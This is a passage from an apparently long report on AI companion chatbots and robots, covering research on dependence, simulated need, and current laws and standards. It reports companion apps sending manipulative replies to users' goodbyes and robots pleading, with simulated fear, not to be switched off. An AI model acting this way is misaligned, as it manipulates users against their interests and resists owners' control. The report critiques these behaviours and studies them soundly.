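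None of these studies established what the chatbot time replaced. Chatbot use that replaces television doesn't reduce time with people, and using a chatbot to prepare for a conversation may increase it. The Association for Psychological Science article describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practiced it with AI were more likely to have the real conversation than those who used AI for something irrelevant. Rehearsing with a supportive chatbot also did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. This is evidence against a contrast effect, at least when people use the chatbot to prepare for talking to someone rather than to avoid it.

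### Teenagers

Teenagers may be the most at risk from easy companions, but research on them is more descriptive than quantitative. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. Some users described the companions as a comfort or a place to rehearse relationships. Others wrote about replacing friends, neglecting school and feeling unable to stop.

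These posts can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, and their instructions for selecting quotations gave priority to dependence. They used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Its classifications agreed fairly well with a check of 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the posters' ages.

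The posts are better evidence of what overreliance is like. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief toward a companion even though they knew it was artificial. Seeing machines as a separate category from people might keep a teenager from thinking less of friends, but it evidently doesn't prevent attachment to the machine.

### Is it an addiction?

The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed six signs of behavioral addiction. The activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes up more and more of their time, causes distress when they stop, conflicts with relationships or work, and draws them back after attempts to quit. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs in 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions, taken from posts in seven Reddit communities.

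Users of romantic companions mostly showed the milder signs of addiction, especially changes in mood. Disruption to daily life and offline relationships was more common among users whose companions acted as coaches or guardians. This is a little surprising, because romantic companions attract most of the worry, and it could matter for care robots such as ElliQ, which do a lot of coaching. But the researchers inferred the signs from what people chose to post, and nobody diagnosed the users. A change in mood is also a weak sign of addiction, since ordinary activities such as walking can cause it.

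Many people don't seem to find companion chatbots very hard to give up. Most of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using it when the trial ended. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who returned about a year later had stopped using the chatbots, even though the researchers had recruited established users. The other three-quarters were still using them, and those who had used them most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. Continued use isn't necessarily a sign of addiction, since people also keep up hobbies they enjoy.

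### What a body might change

Hardly any of this research involved a physical companion. Petrova (2026) reports on research in which AI companions improved users' mental health but damaged their offline connections. Both effects were stronger when users met the companion through augmented reality instead of text. Augmented reality makes a companion appear to be in the room, as a robot would be, but users can't touch it.

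Some robots already behave in ways that Kirk and colleagues would count as relationship-seeking. The Hyodol doll's line "I waited for you all day" combines a simulated emotion with a claim to have experienced something. If people respond to robots as they did to the chatbots, owners might enjoy such lines less after a few weeks but still be sad to lose the robot. A maker who looked only at how often people talked to the robot could then easily underestimate how much ending its online service would hurt them.

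A robot's effect on time with people depends heavily on where it is used. A teenager can take a chatbot to school and ignore the people at lunch, but a tabletop robot can take up only the hours its owner spends at home. An older person who lives alone has no company for the robot to displace during most of those hours. The BOCCO emo trial enrolled such people and found no significant change in their contact with friends and relatives. The danger is greater in a shared home, where the owner may be occupied with the robot when somebody else wants to talk.

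## Companions designed to have needs, limits and disagreements

Companion machines can be designed to make demands on people. Since the 1990s, toy makers have sold machines that require attention, and some roboticists build robots that can't do their job unless a person helps. Some of these demands may benefit owners, while others mostly keep people using the product.

### How machines ask for care

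The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped Japanese toy from 1996, had a small screen showing a creature whose hunger and happiness meters ran down over time. If the owner kept ignoring its beeps, the creature died, and the owner could hatch a new one. Furby, a furry talking toy that Turkle sent home with schoolchildren, complained of hunger until somebody pressed its tongue.

Lovot, a Japanese robot on wheels with a soft, warm body, asks for affection instead of food. The Gadgeteer, a technology website, says it has no practical use by design, since it takes the place of a pet. One importer quotes about $7,000 for it, including "lifetime living expenses".

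Nicobo, a knitted ball with a tail, can't move around and sometimes ignores people who speak to it. In Panasonic's *Why the World Needs “Weak” Robots Like NICOBO* (2023), project leader Yoichiro Masuda says the team removed all its functions so that users would have "absolutely no expectations" of it. In the comparison-level model, this lowers users' standard before the robot arrives. Masuda also hopes that paying the monthly fee will feel like a commitment, similar to giving a dog a home. The fee does demand something of the owner, but it is hard to see what it teaches anyone about care.

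| Machine | What triggers the need | How the machine displays it | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamagotchi | An internal clock | Beeps and empty meters | Pressing buttons |
| Furby | Time without "food" | Says it is hungry | Pressing its tongue |
| Lovot | A person nearby | Rolls up and raises its arms | Picking it up and holding it |
| Sociable Trash Box | Litter on the ground | Stops and makes a sound | Putting the litter in |
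| Talking-Bones | A gap in its story | Hesitates and asks for the word | Supplying the word |
| Eilik | Someone lifting it | Frightened face and trembling | Stroking its head |

Panasonic developed Nicobo with Michio Okada of Toyohashi University of Technology, who calls machines that depend on people "weak robots". *Weak Robots* (Okada, 2023) traces the idea to a visit to a kindergarten with a simple robot called Muu. Muu was meant to tell the children which building blocks to use, but they grew tired of its clumsiness and started looking after it instead.

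Okada's best-known weak robot, the Sociable Trash Box, is essentially a laundry basket on motorized wheels. According to *The Robot that Won't Help You*, it finds litter with a camera and an infrared sensor but cannot pick anything up. A newer version stops beside a scrap of paper, says "Moco!" and bows slightly when somebody drops the paper in. Okada kept its speech vague because a robot that said "Please pick up this trash!" would seem to be giving orders. At one playground, children filled the robots and then began sorting the garbage, putting bottles in the red robot and paper in the gray one.

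Talking-Bones tells children the folk tale of Momotaro, a boy who comes out of a giant peach, but it forgets important words, so the children have to work out what it is trying to say. In one session they argued about whether Momotaro or a baby came out of the peach, and laughed when they settled on the baby. Helping the robot tell its story takes more thought about somebody else than pressing Furby's tongue does. But Okada's evidence is observational, with no comparison group of children whose robot could remember the story.

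### Honest limits, disagreement and simulated need

A robot can cause friction by having an honest limit (something it can't do or doesn't know), by disagreeing with its owner for a good reason (warranted disagreement), or by displaying a simulated need. Two examples in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) help distinguish limits from disagreement. One robot doesn't bring a sandwich because it can't get the ingredients, and another won't bring a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. Shopping would let the first robot bring the sandwich, but the second would still refuse to bring the beer.

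The categories can overlap. A robot with a low battery can report its charge level or say that it is starving. The Trash Box has no arms, so its limit is real, although Okada chose to leave them off. Talking-Bones only simulates forgetting, since a machine that can recite the rest of a story could easily store the missing word.

Even a robot's real limits can pressure people. *Choreographing Trash Cans* (Axelsson and Sikau, 2025) describes two fictional robots that need a ten-year-old girl to pick up her tissue. One is pastel pink and sobs until passersby stare at her, while its camera records her behavior. The other looks like a garden planter, chimes softly and keeps no personal data. Critics have already described cuteness in home robots as a "dark pattern", a design that steers users against their own interests.

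### Robots that admit mistakes

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot's remarks change how people talk to each other. The researchers put 153 people into groups of three, and each group played 30 rounds of a railroad-building game with a small humanoid robot. If one player failed, the whole group failed. After each round, the robot made a "vulnerable" remark, made a neutral remark about the game, or stayed silent.

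People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people. Those with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, though not as more supportive.

Only some of the robot's remarks admitted mistakes. Others were corny jokes or invented stories, such as one about its undefeated soccer team. The researchers had also arranged for the robot to fail twice, so the mistakes it admitted were staged. The experiment is good evidence that a chatty, self-deprecating robot can loosen up a group of people who mostly don't know each other, but it doesn't show that a robot should admit its mistakes. To find out what honesty contributes, researchers would need to compare a robot that only admits errors with one that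 only tells jokes.

A helpful robot can also reduce the support that people give each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes teams of one robot and three people, two of whom formed an in-group while the third was an outsider. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider spoke more, but the other two people gave the outsider fewer signs of listening, such as "mm-hm". The robot's support may have replaced some of the support that those two would otherwise have given.

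Robots that admit errors may not deter many buyers. In *Social Companion Robots to Reduce Isolation*, Ghafurian, Ellard and Dautenhahn (2021) surveyed 102 people in Canada in 2020 and another 132 in 2021 about what matters in a companion robot. Respondents chose "not making mistakes" least often of the listed features, and "not requiring much maintenance" and "recognizing you" most often.

Respondents' preference for low maintenance may not count against robots that need care. They could tick as many features as they liked and didn't rank them. Many probably took "maintenance" to mean charging and repairs, and someone who dislikes those might still enjoy a robot that asks for a hug.

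### A week with Eilik

Eilik is a desk robot about five inches tall with a screen for a face. When someone lifts it, it looks frightened and vibrates as if trembling, and stroking its head may calm it. Touching its belly can make it act angry and pretend to throw a weapon. In *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, Li and Xu (2026) asked 20 university students to live with one for a week, keep diaries and then give an interview.

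Some students liked how little Eilik expected of them. One valued not having to make herself "presentable" for it, and others liked being able to vent without consequences. But most lost interest as its reactions became predictable. One student said that even being hurt by a person "just helps you grow", whereas Eilik would not make her more emotionally mature.

An easy companion seems to have reminded these students of what they valued in people, which is mildly reassuring about expectations. But the interviewers had asked them to compare robots with people, which may have prompted the reflection. A week with a robot that says only a few short phrases is also a weak test of what a better one might do over a year.

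Eilik was more successful as something to share. Many students introduced it to their friends, and one let a friend keep it overnight. Another took it to a community dinner, where people came over to see what it could do. A student who had grown a little bored with Eilik enjoyed it again when she saw other people's reactions. These accounts suggest that the mediator effect reported in care homes can also occur among young people, though it may depend on novelty. The study had no comparison group that received another novelty, such as an unusual board game.

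What brought people together here was curiosity about Eilik, and its simulated fear may have had little to do with it.

### Does simulated need teach care?

Okada argues that people need to care for someone or something, and that feeling responsible for something small and vulnerable can ease loneliness. Some owners seem to respond this way. Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, studied older South Koreans who live alone with the talking doll Hyodol, and found "reciprocity and mutual care" among the ways they related to it. For someone who misses being needed, such a relationship may be a benefit in itself, even if they learn nothing from it.

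In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot*, Cagiltay, Michaelis and colleagues (2022) asked children aged 8 to 12 and their parents how they would look after a robot. The families suggested cleaning it, protecting it from falls and pets, giving it affection, and charging it as a way of feeding it. One child wanted to charge it at breakfast so that they could all eat "together as a family". But many children admitted they might struggle to keep up the care without a routine, and two expected to need their parents' help.

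The researchers then compared two kinds of care. Five children dressed a robot called Micky in paper pajamas, read to it, hugged it and tucked it in. Another five also read to Micky, but sorted its books and tidied its toys and clothes instead of hugging it. The children who cared for Micky directly felt closer to it, scoring 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 for the others. All five in the first group whispered once it "fell asleep", while none in the second did. The children who did chores saw Micky as more sociable and intelligent.

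With five children in each group, these results are only suggestive. The paper also reports that direct care made children feel significantly more comfortable with Micky and more like friends, but its test statistics imply a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both groups looked after the robot, so the experiment can't show what would happen without any care.

More importantly, the study measured how children felt about the robot, not whether they became more patient with, for example, a younger brother. To test whether simulated need teaches care, researchers could give some families a robot that asks for attention and others the same robot with its requests switched off, then observe after a few months how the children treat a pet or sibling. None of the studies described here did this.

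There is some reason to expect disappointing results. One of the Eilik students said that if a friend reacted badly to something she had meant kindly, she would have to ask why, and couldn't fix it just by putting the friend in a good mood. Eilik's distress always ends when someone strokes its head. A person who learned to respond to distress in one fixed way might make things worse for an upset friend. Talking-Bones seems more promising because the children had to listen and guess.

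Simulated need can also harm users, such as a person with dementia who believes a robotic cat is really hungry. For other users, what triggers a need can help show whether it exploits them. Litter triggers the Trash Box's need, and a clock triggers the Tamagotchi's. A need that appears only when the user tries to leave is more suspicious, because it has little purpose except to keep them there.

### Neediness at the moment of goodbye

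Companion chatbots often respond to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, with rates of 13.5% for Chai, 31% for Replika and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so an AI companion can let users leave without manipulating them.

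The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps, implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, so real users might see different rates. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the neediness may come from the characters rather than from a company's plan to keep users online.

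De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion answered with the kinds of replies the researchers had found in the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
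|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the increase in messages after every manipulative reply. Guilt explained none of the increase, though people might feel guiltier about leaving a companion they had known for months.

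Among people who wrote back after the chatbot said it needed them, 54% replied politely, and one reassured it, "You have been more than enough." Such courtesy is welcome between people, but here it mainly gave the chatbot another chance to keep them talking.

Open neediness may also be bad for business. It added less time to conversations than any other tactic and made people much more inclined to quit. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) similarly found that people reading simulated conversations liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots showed companionship behaviors, including claims to have emotions and desires. De Freitas warned developers about lost users and legal liability in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). However, the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit,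 so the loss of customers won't stop companies from using it.

A robot could use the same tactics on someone about to leave home. Hyodol's line about having waited all day is milder because the doll says it when its owner returns, but an owner who expects to hear it might still feel guilty about going out.

### Robots that object or refuse

Some robots are programmed to object to how people treat them. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes an experiment in which a robot asked people not to turn it off and said it was afraid of the dark. Fourteen participants left it on. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. The objection worked on these people, but it relied on simulated fear and made it harder for them to turn the robot off, which any owner should feel free to do.

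A robot's pleas don't stop everyone from mistreating it. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people stole from a robot in a public place and touched it aggressively. Some stopped when the robot asked them to, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until the experimenter intervened. Nobody treated the human in the same study that way. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers asked people to hit a robot with a mallet. Most did not protest, though three refused.

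A robot's appearance and manner also affect how people treat it. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating robots and found that how humanlike a robot was affected whether viewers gave it moral consideration. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites studies in which people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. If people respect a robot's objection mainly because they like the robot, they learn little about respecting a refusal from someone they don't like.

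A robot that refuses a request for the sake of its user or someone else is different from one that pleads for its own sake. A guide-dog robot that won't step into traffic protects its owner, and it needs no feelings to justify stopping. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares two replies to a supervisor who asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy. One begins "I'm worried this is unsafe", while the other says that the robot can't lift the crate safely but could bring a dolly. Both refusals are warranted, but the robot claims to be worried only in the first, and the second gives the supervisor an alternative.

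### Which kinds of friction help

Warranted disagreement has the most direct evidence of benefiting human relationships. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to apologize after a chatbot disapproved than after it agreed, though the experiments had no neutral group and involved no robots. A robot can also misjudge who was at fault, and its unwarranted disagreement might then do harm.

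The case that robots improve relationships by admitting their limits is weaker. Traeger and colleagues' robot got people to talk, but nobody knows how much its admissions contributed. A robot should be honest about its limits anyway, because an owner who doesn't know that it misheard a question about medication could get hurt.

The clearest effects of simulated need are on attachment and engagement, and no study described here found that it made anyone kinder to a person or an animal. It may still be worthwhile for people who want something to look after. A doll can be designed to ask for a pat on the head without also objecting when its owner goes out to see friends.

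## What laws, standards and developers' rules already require

Since July 15, 2026, Chinese law has required AI companions to stop promptly when a user wants to leave. Few other rules deal so directly with how an artificial companion behaves toward its user. Legislators elsewhere have concentrated on suicide, children and users who mistake a machine for a person. They usually had chatbots in mind, so whether their laws cover a robot often depends on whether it can talk.

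### American laws written for chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The definition doesn't require a screen, so it covers a talking robot as well as an app. It probably doesn't cover Paro, the robot seal, which can't hold a conversation.

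The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to stir emotions. A talking companion robot is meant to do both. The law is less clear about machines that people buy for another purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about general-purpose conversational products, which could include a humanoid that does the laundry and also chats.

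Companies covered by the California law must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also disclose that the companion isn't human, though for adults this applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The maker of a talking robot dog could probably omit the notice, since few people would mistake the dog for a human. According to a California legislative committee analysis, the law responds to concerns that included effects on "real-world relationships", but none of the law's requirements deals with relationships.

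New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law applies to systems that simulate a "human or human-like relationship" by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has no exemption for physical devices, so it could cover ElliQ, the tabletop robot that New York gives to some older residents.

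Besides crisis referrals, New York requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is due at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. The companion can speak it aloud. Neither state's companion law requires a company to tell users when a person is behind the machine, as one was in the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo.

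On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers spoken as well as written conversation and lists 12 "unsafe" features, including flattery, suggestions that the companion is alive or feels human emotions, emotional appeals, and the use of personal information the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier. Hyodol, the Korean doll that tells its owner it loves her, probably has several of these features.

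Companies may not provide the listed features to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. Adults can't just declare their age, but companies must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. Once a company has established that a user is an adult, this law doesn't limit how much its companion can flatter them. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each.

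American protection against dependence is similarly limited to minors. Just Security, in *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, reports that no American statute generally prohibits making adults emotionally dependent. Laws that take effect in Washington and Oregon in January 2027 restrict tactics such as simulated abandonment, but only for minors. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that a California law signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

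### Bans on talking toys

California and New York have banned the sale of toys that contain an AI companion. California's ban passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) covers physical products intended for play by children under 16, and the ban expires on January 1, 2031.

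New York's ban on AI chatbot toys, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11144--B* (2026), lasts five years and starts 90 days after signing, too late for Christmas 2026. The governor's office, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), announced the signing on November 24 and cited a consumer group's tests in which some toys discussed sexually explicit topics and some "acted upset when a child had to leave". De Freitas and colleagues found similarly needy behavior in companion apps when users said goodbye.

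The New York ban uses the definition of an AI companion in the state's 2025 law, so it covers a toy only if the toy does all three things listed there. A manufacturer might avoid the ban by removing unprompted questions about the child's emotions. The toy would still have to comply with the October law, which covers almost any conversational AI.

Both bans depend on the age of the intended user. Neither would likely cover Hyodol, which is meant for older people, even if a visiting grandchild played with it. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions two similar bills, a federal one and one in Maryland that failed.

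### China's rule on dependence and real relationships

China's measures come closest to addressing concerns about companions designed to be easier than real relationships. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Talking robots seem to be covered, but a robot that behaves like an animal may not be, because it doesn't imitate a person.

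Article 8 of China's rules on AI companions prohibits catering to users excessively in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Translators differ on whether a service must do all of this to break the rule. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) uses "and", as does the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Just Security uses "or". If "and" is right, regulators must show that a companion damaged somebody's relationships, which researchers have struggled to do even with a year of survey data.

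Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction. This rule is easier to apply to a company that advertises its product as better than friends than to one that only profits when users stay home. Providers must also be able to warn users about overdependence and give guidance on emotional boundaries. Users of all ages get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and providers may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. That last rule would clearly apply to the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

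The measures encourage companionship services for older people but require guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt help. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, the stricter draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives or acquaintances. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so these measures don't stop a company from selling an older person a robot that talks like their son.

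Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, complied by shutting down their customized personas on the day the measures took effect, after ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas modeled on dead relatives. A rule against dependence thus led to a sudden loss for people who were already attached. The measures require companies to give notice before ending a service, but not to help users through the loss.

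It is also unclear who is responsible when one company builds the robot and another supplies its language model. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the measures for not making clear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, doubt that a body makes emotional manipulation worse. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, they argue that text and voice companions leave more to the imagination and meet less real-world friction. They think a body mainly adds other dangers, such as collisions and constant recording inside the home. They expect that companion robots may also need an expert ethics review under separate Chinese rules.

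### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to AI systems whether or not they have a body or can talk, so it is the only law discussed here that clearly covers a robot pet that uses AI but doesn't speak. It bans using manipulation or deception to seriously distort people's decisions, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They might cover a robot that pressured a confused owner into buying expensive upgrades, but almost certainly not one that made her friends seem dull.

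Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. 段 and colleagues report that members of the European Parliament want to class AI companions as "high-risk", which would bring much heavier obligations. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

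### Standards for robots

The best-known international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482 (2014), deals mainly with physical safety, so a robot could meet all its requirements and still tell its owner that her daughter doesn't deserve her. The standard covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people, but it excludes toys.

Other standards deal with emotional effects but are voluntary. BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design, treats deception and robot addiction as hazards that designers should assess, as they would physical hazards. IEEE 7014 (2024), from an international engineering association, covers robots and software that detect, respond to or simulate emotions.

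The oldest and most relevant guidance is the Principles of Robotics, which a group of British researchers drew up in 2010. One principle is that designers should not use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users. In their commentary, the researchers accept robot pets as a source of comfort but warn that a manufacturer could extract money from an attached owner by claiming that the robot has needs. The principles have no legal force, and they rule out simulated need only when it is used to exploit users.

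### Rules for the models inside the robots

Some companies that build language models publish rules for how the models should behave. These rules can affect a companion robot if its maker uses one of those models for conversation.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, discourages flattery and the pursuit of engagement for its own sake. Claude may offer emotional support, but should also care whether the person has other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is sensible but hard to apply to someone who has gradually stopped missing her friends.

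In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, it added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. For a companion robot, this section is more specific than anything in the American statutes.

Neither document binds a robot's maker as a law would, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow either one. A model developer's rules also don't govern scripted lines, such as those Hyodol's maker wrote. Robot makers don't seem to publish comparable rules for the finished product, so buyers must rely on advertisements and interviews to learn how a robot will respond when they complain about their family.

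### A talking robot dog for a widow

Suppose a company sells a robot dog to an 80-year-old widow who lives alone and doesn't have dementia. The dog uses a language model, remembers what she tells it, asks how she feels and says it missed her. The table shows which rules would matter.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | What it would mean for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots and talking robots | In force | Crisis referrals; probably no notice that the dog isn't human |
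| New York, 2025 law | Chatbots and talking robots | In force | Crisis referrals and regular notices |
| New York, October 2026 law | Chatbots and talking robots | Starts January 2027 | An age check before the dog may flatter her or claim feelings |
| California and New York toy bans | Children's toys with AI companions | Signed; New York's starts in 2027 | Nothing, since the dog isn't for children |
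| China's measures | Chatbots and probably talking robots | In force | Limits on inducing dependence, easy exit, guidance for older users |
| EU AI Act | Chatbots and robots, including silent ones | Bans and disclosure duty in force | Protection from seriously harmful manipulation |
| ISO 13482 | Some physical robots | Voluntary | Physical safety, if the dog falls within its scope |
| BS 8611 and the Principles of Robotics | Physical robots | Voluntary | Attention to deception and exploitation |
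| IEEE 7014 | Chatbots and robots | Voluntary | Attention to simulated emotion |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules | Their own models, in a chatbot or a robot | Company policy | Less flattery and more regard for her other ties |

If the company removed the dog's voice, the American laws would probably no longer apply, although she might love it just as much.

The notices may do little for her, because she already knows that the dog is a machine. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that if it tells her that her daughter was unkind, a reminder that it isn't human is unlikely to undo the effect. The American laws don't stop it from taking her side. China's measures might, but only if the flattery was excessive and had the effects the measures specify.

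Visitors can also talk to a robot in a living room without signing in, a problem that phone apps mostly avoid. Her ten-year-old grandson, for example, can talk to the dog when he visits. New York's October law requires companies to check a user's age before providing flattery or simulated affection, but it doesn't specify how to do this for a machine that talks to whoever is in the room.

She has little protection if the company fails. China requires companies to give notice before ending a service, but the California and New York companion laws don't. None of these laws requires the company to keep the dog talking or give her the software to run it herself. The maker of the children's robot Moxie eventually gave its customers such software.

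### Rules about what people expect of each other

None of the laws described here mentions changes in what users expect of other people. China's Article 8 refers only to dependence, addiction and damaged relationships. However, a law firm's interpretation by 段 and colleagues links the article to this concern. They say that an AI's endless patience and positivity may alter users' expectations of real relationships and weaken their ability to socialize.

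A rule about damage could easily fail to cover a change in expectations. In the three-week Stanford and Oxford experiment, for example, a regulator who looked only at time spent with other people would have missed the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction.

A law against raising people's standards for relationships would be difficult to write, and the evidence is probably too weak to justify one. Legislators can more easily regulate the behavior that might raise those standards, as New York has done by restricting flattery. A company may still turn flattery back on for any user who passes an age check.

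## How a companion robot should behave, and how to test it

Even without a law requiring it, a maker can build a robot that flatters less and lets its owner leave. Research on robots and chatbots supports ten norms for such a robot, some much more strongly than others. The table gives the best evidence for each norm and what users would lose if the robot followed it.

| Norm | Best evidence | Cost to users |
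|---|---|---|
| Stay recognizably a machine | Argument, with indirect support from a chatbot trial | A weaker illusion of company |
| Disagree when there is good reason | Chatbot trials | Some annoyance, and some mistaken objections |
| State real limits without inventing suffering | A robot trial | For some owners, less of a feeling that the robot needs them |
| Never obstruct a goodbye | Chatbot trials and a robot trial | Almost none |
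| Never claim to be better than people | Correlation | A missing compliment |
| Support existing relationships without nagging | Argument, with observations from care homes | Some unwelcome suggestions |
| Follow separate rules for dementia | Small robot studies | Carers' time, and a less lively robot |
| Follow separate rules for children | Argument, with accounts from teenagers | Less time with the robot |
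| Give notice and keep basic functions when service ends | Correlation and an opinion survey | A higher price |
| Judge success by life outside the device | Argument, with indirect support from a chatbot trial | Questions about private life |

### Honest, and not always agreeable

A companion robot should be recognizable as a machine and should answer truthfully when anyone asks what it is. Friendly conversation can change how people see a machine even when they know what it is. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to friendlier versions of a chatbot came to see it relatively more as a friend than as a tool. Their beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious also shifted. The trial did not test whether honesty about being a machine makes a difference.

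Constantly reminding people that a companion robot is a machine may do little good. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. A reminder could therefore encourage people to confide more and grow more attached, or make an isolated person feel even more alone. The paper is an argument rather than a trial, but it is a good reason to prefer a design that makes it obvious the robot is a machine over repeated notices.

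The robot should also disagree when it has good reason, for example if its owner blames someone on thin evidence. This norm has the best experimental support, since people who had discussed a quarrel with a disapproving chatbot were more willing to apologize than people whose chatbot had agreed with them. But a robot can easily disagree too strongly. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) points out that talking robots can influence people's moral norms, for better or worse, and argues that a robot's response to a wrong should be proportionate. If its owner grumbles about a son's late phone call, the robot should make a mild remark at most, but it should object more firmly if the owner plans to cut the son out of a will over that one call.

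A companion robot usually hears only the user's side of a conflict. It can't tell whether an absent daughter is thoughtless, busy or cruel, so it shouldn't condemn or defend her. If the user guesses at her motives, the robot can honestly reply, "I don't know why she did that," which avoids confirming the guess without taking the daughter's side.

A companion robot should plainly report its real limits, such as mishearing, making mistakes and running low on battery. It should not present them as fear or pain, because people respond to such displays even when they have barely met the robot. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, gave people only about ten minutes with a robot before letting them switch it off. When it pleaded with them not to, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with one of 42 when it stayed silent.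 Those who did switch it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds when it pleaded and 4.7 seconds when it stayed silent.

The plea affected people even when the robot had behaved like a machine until then. People in that group who switched it off hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, perhaps because the sudden emotion surprised them. A maker therefore can't assume that an occasional plea from a businesslike robot will affect no one.

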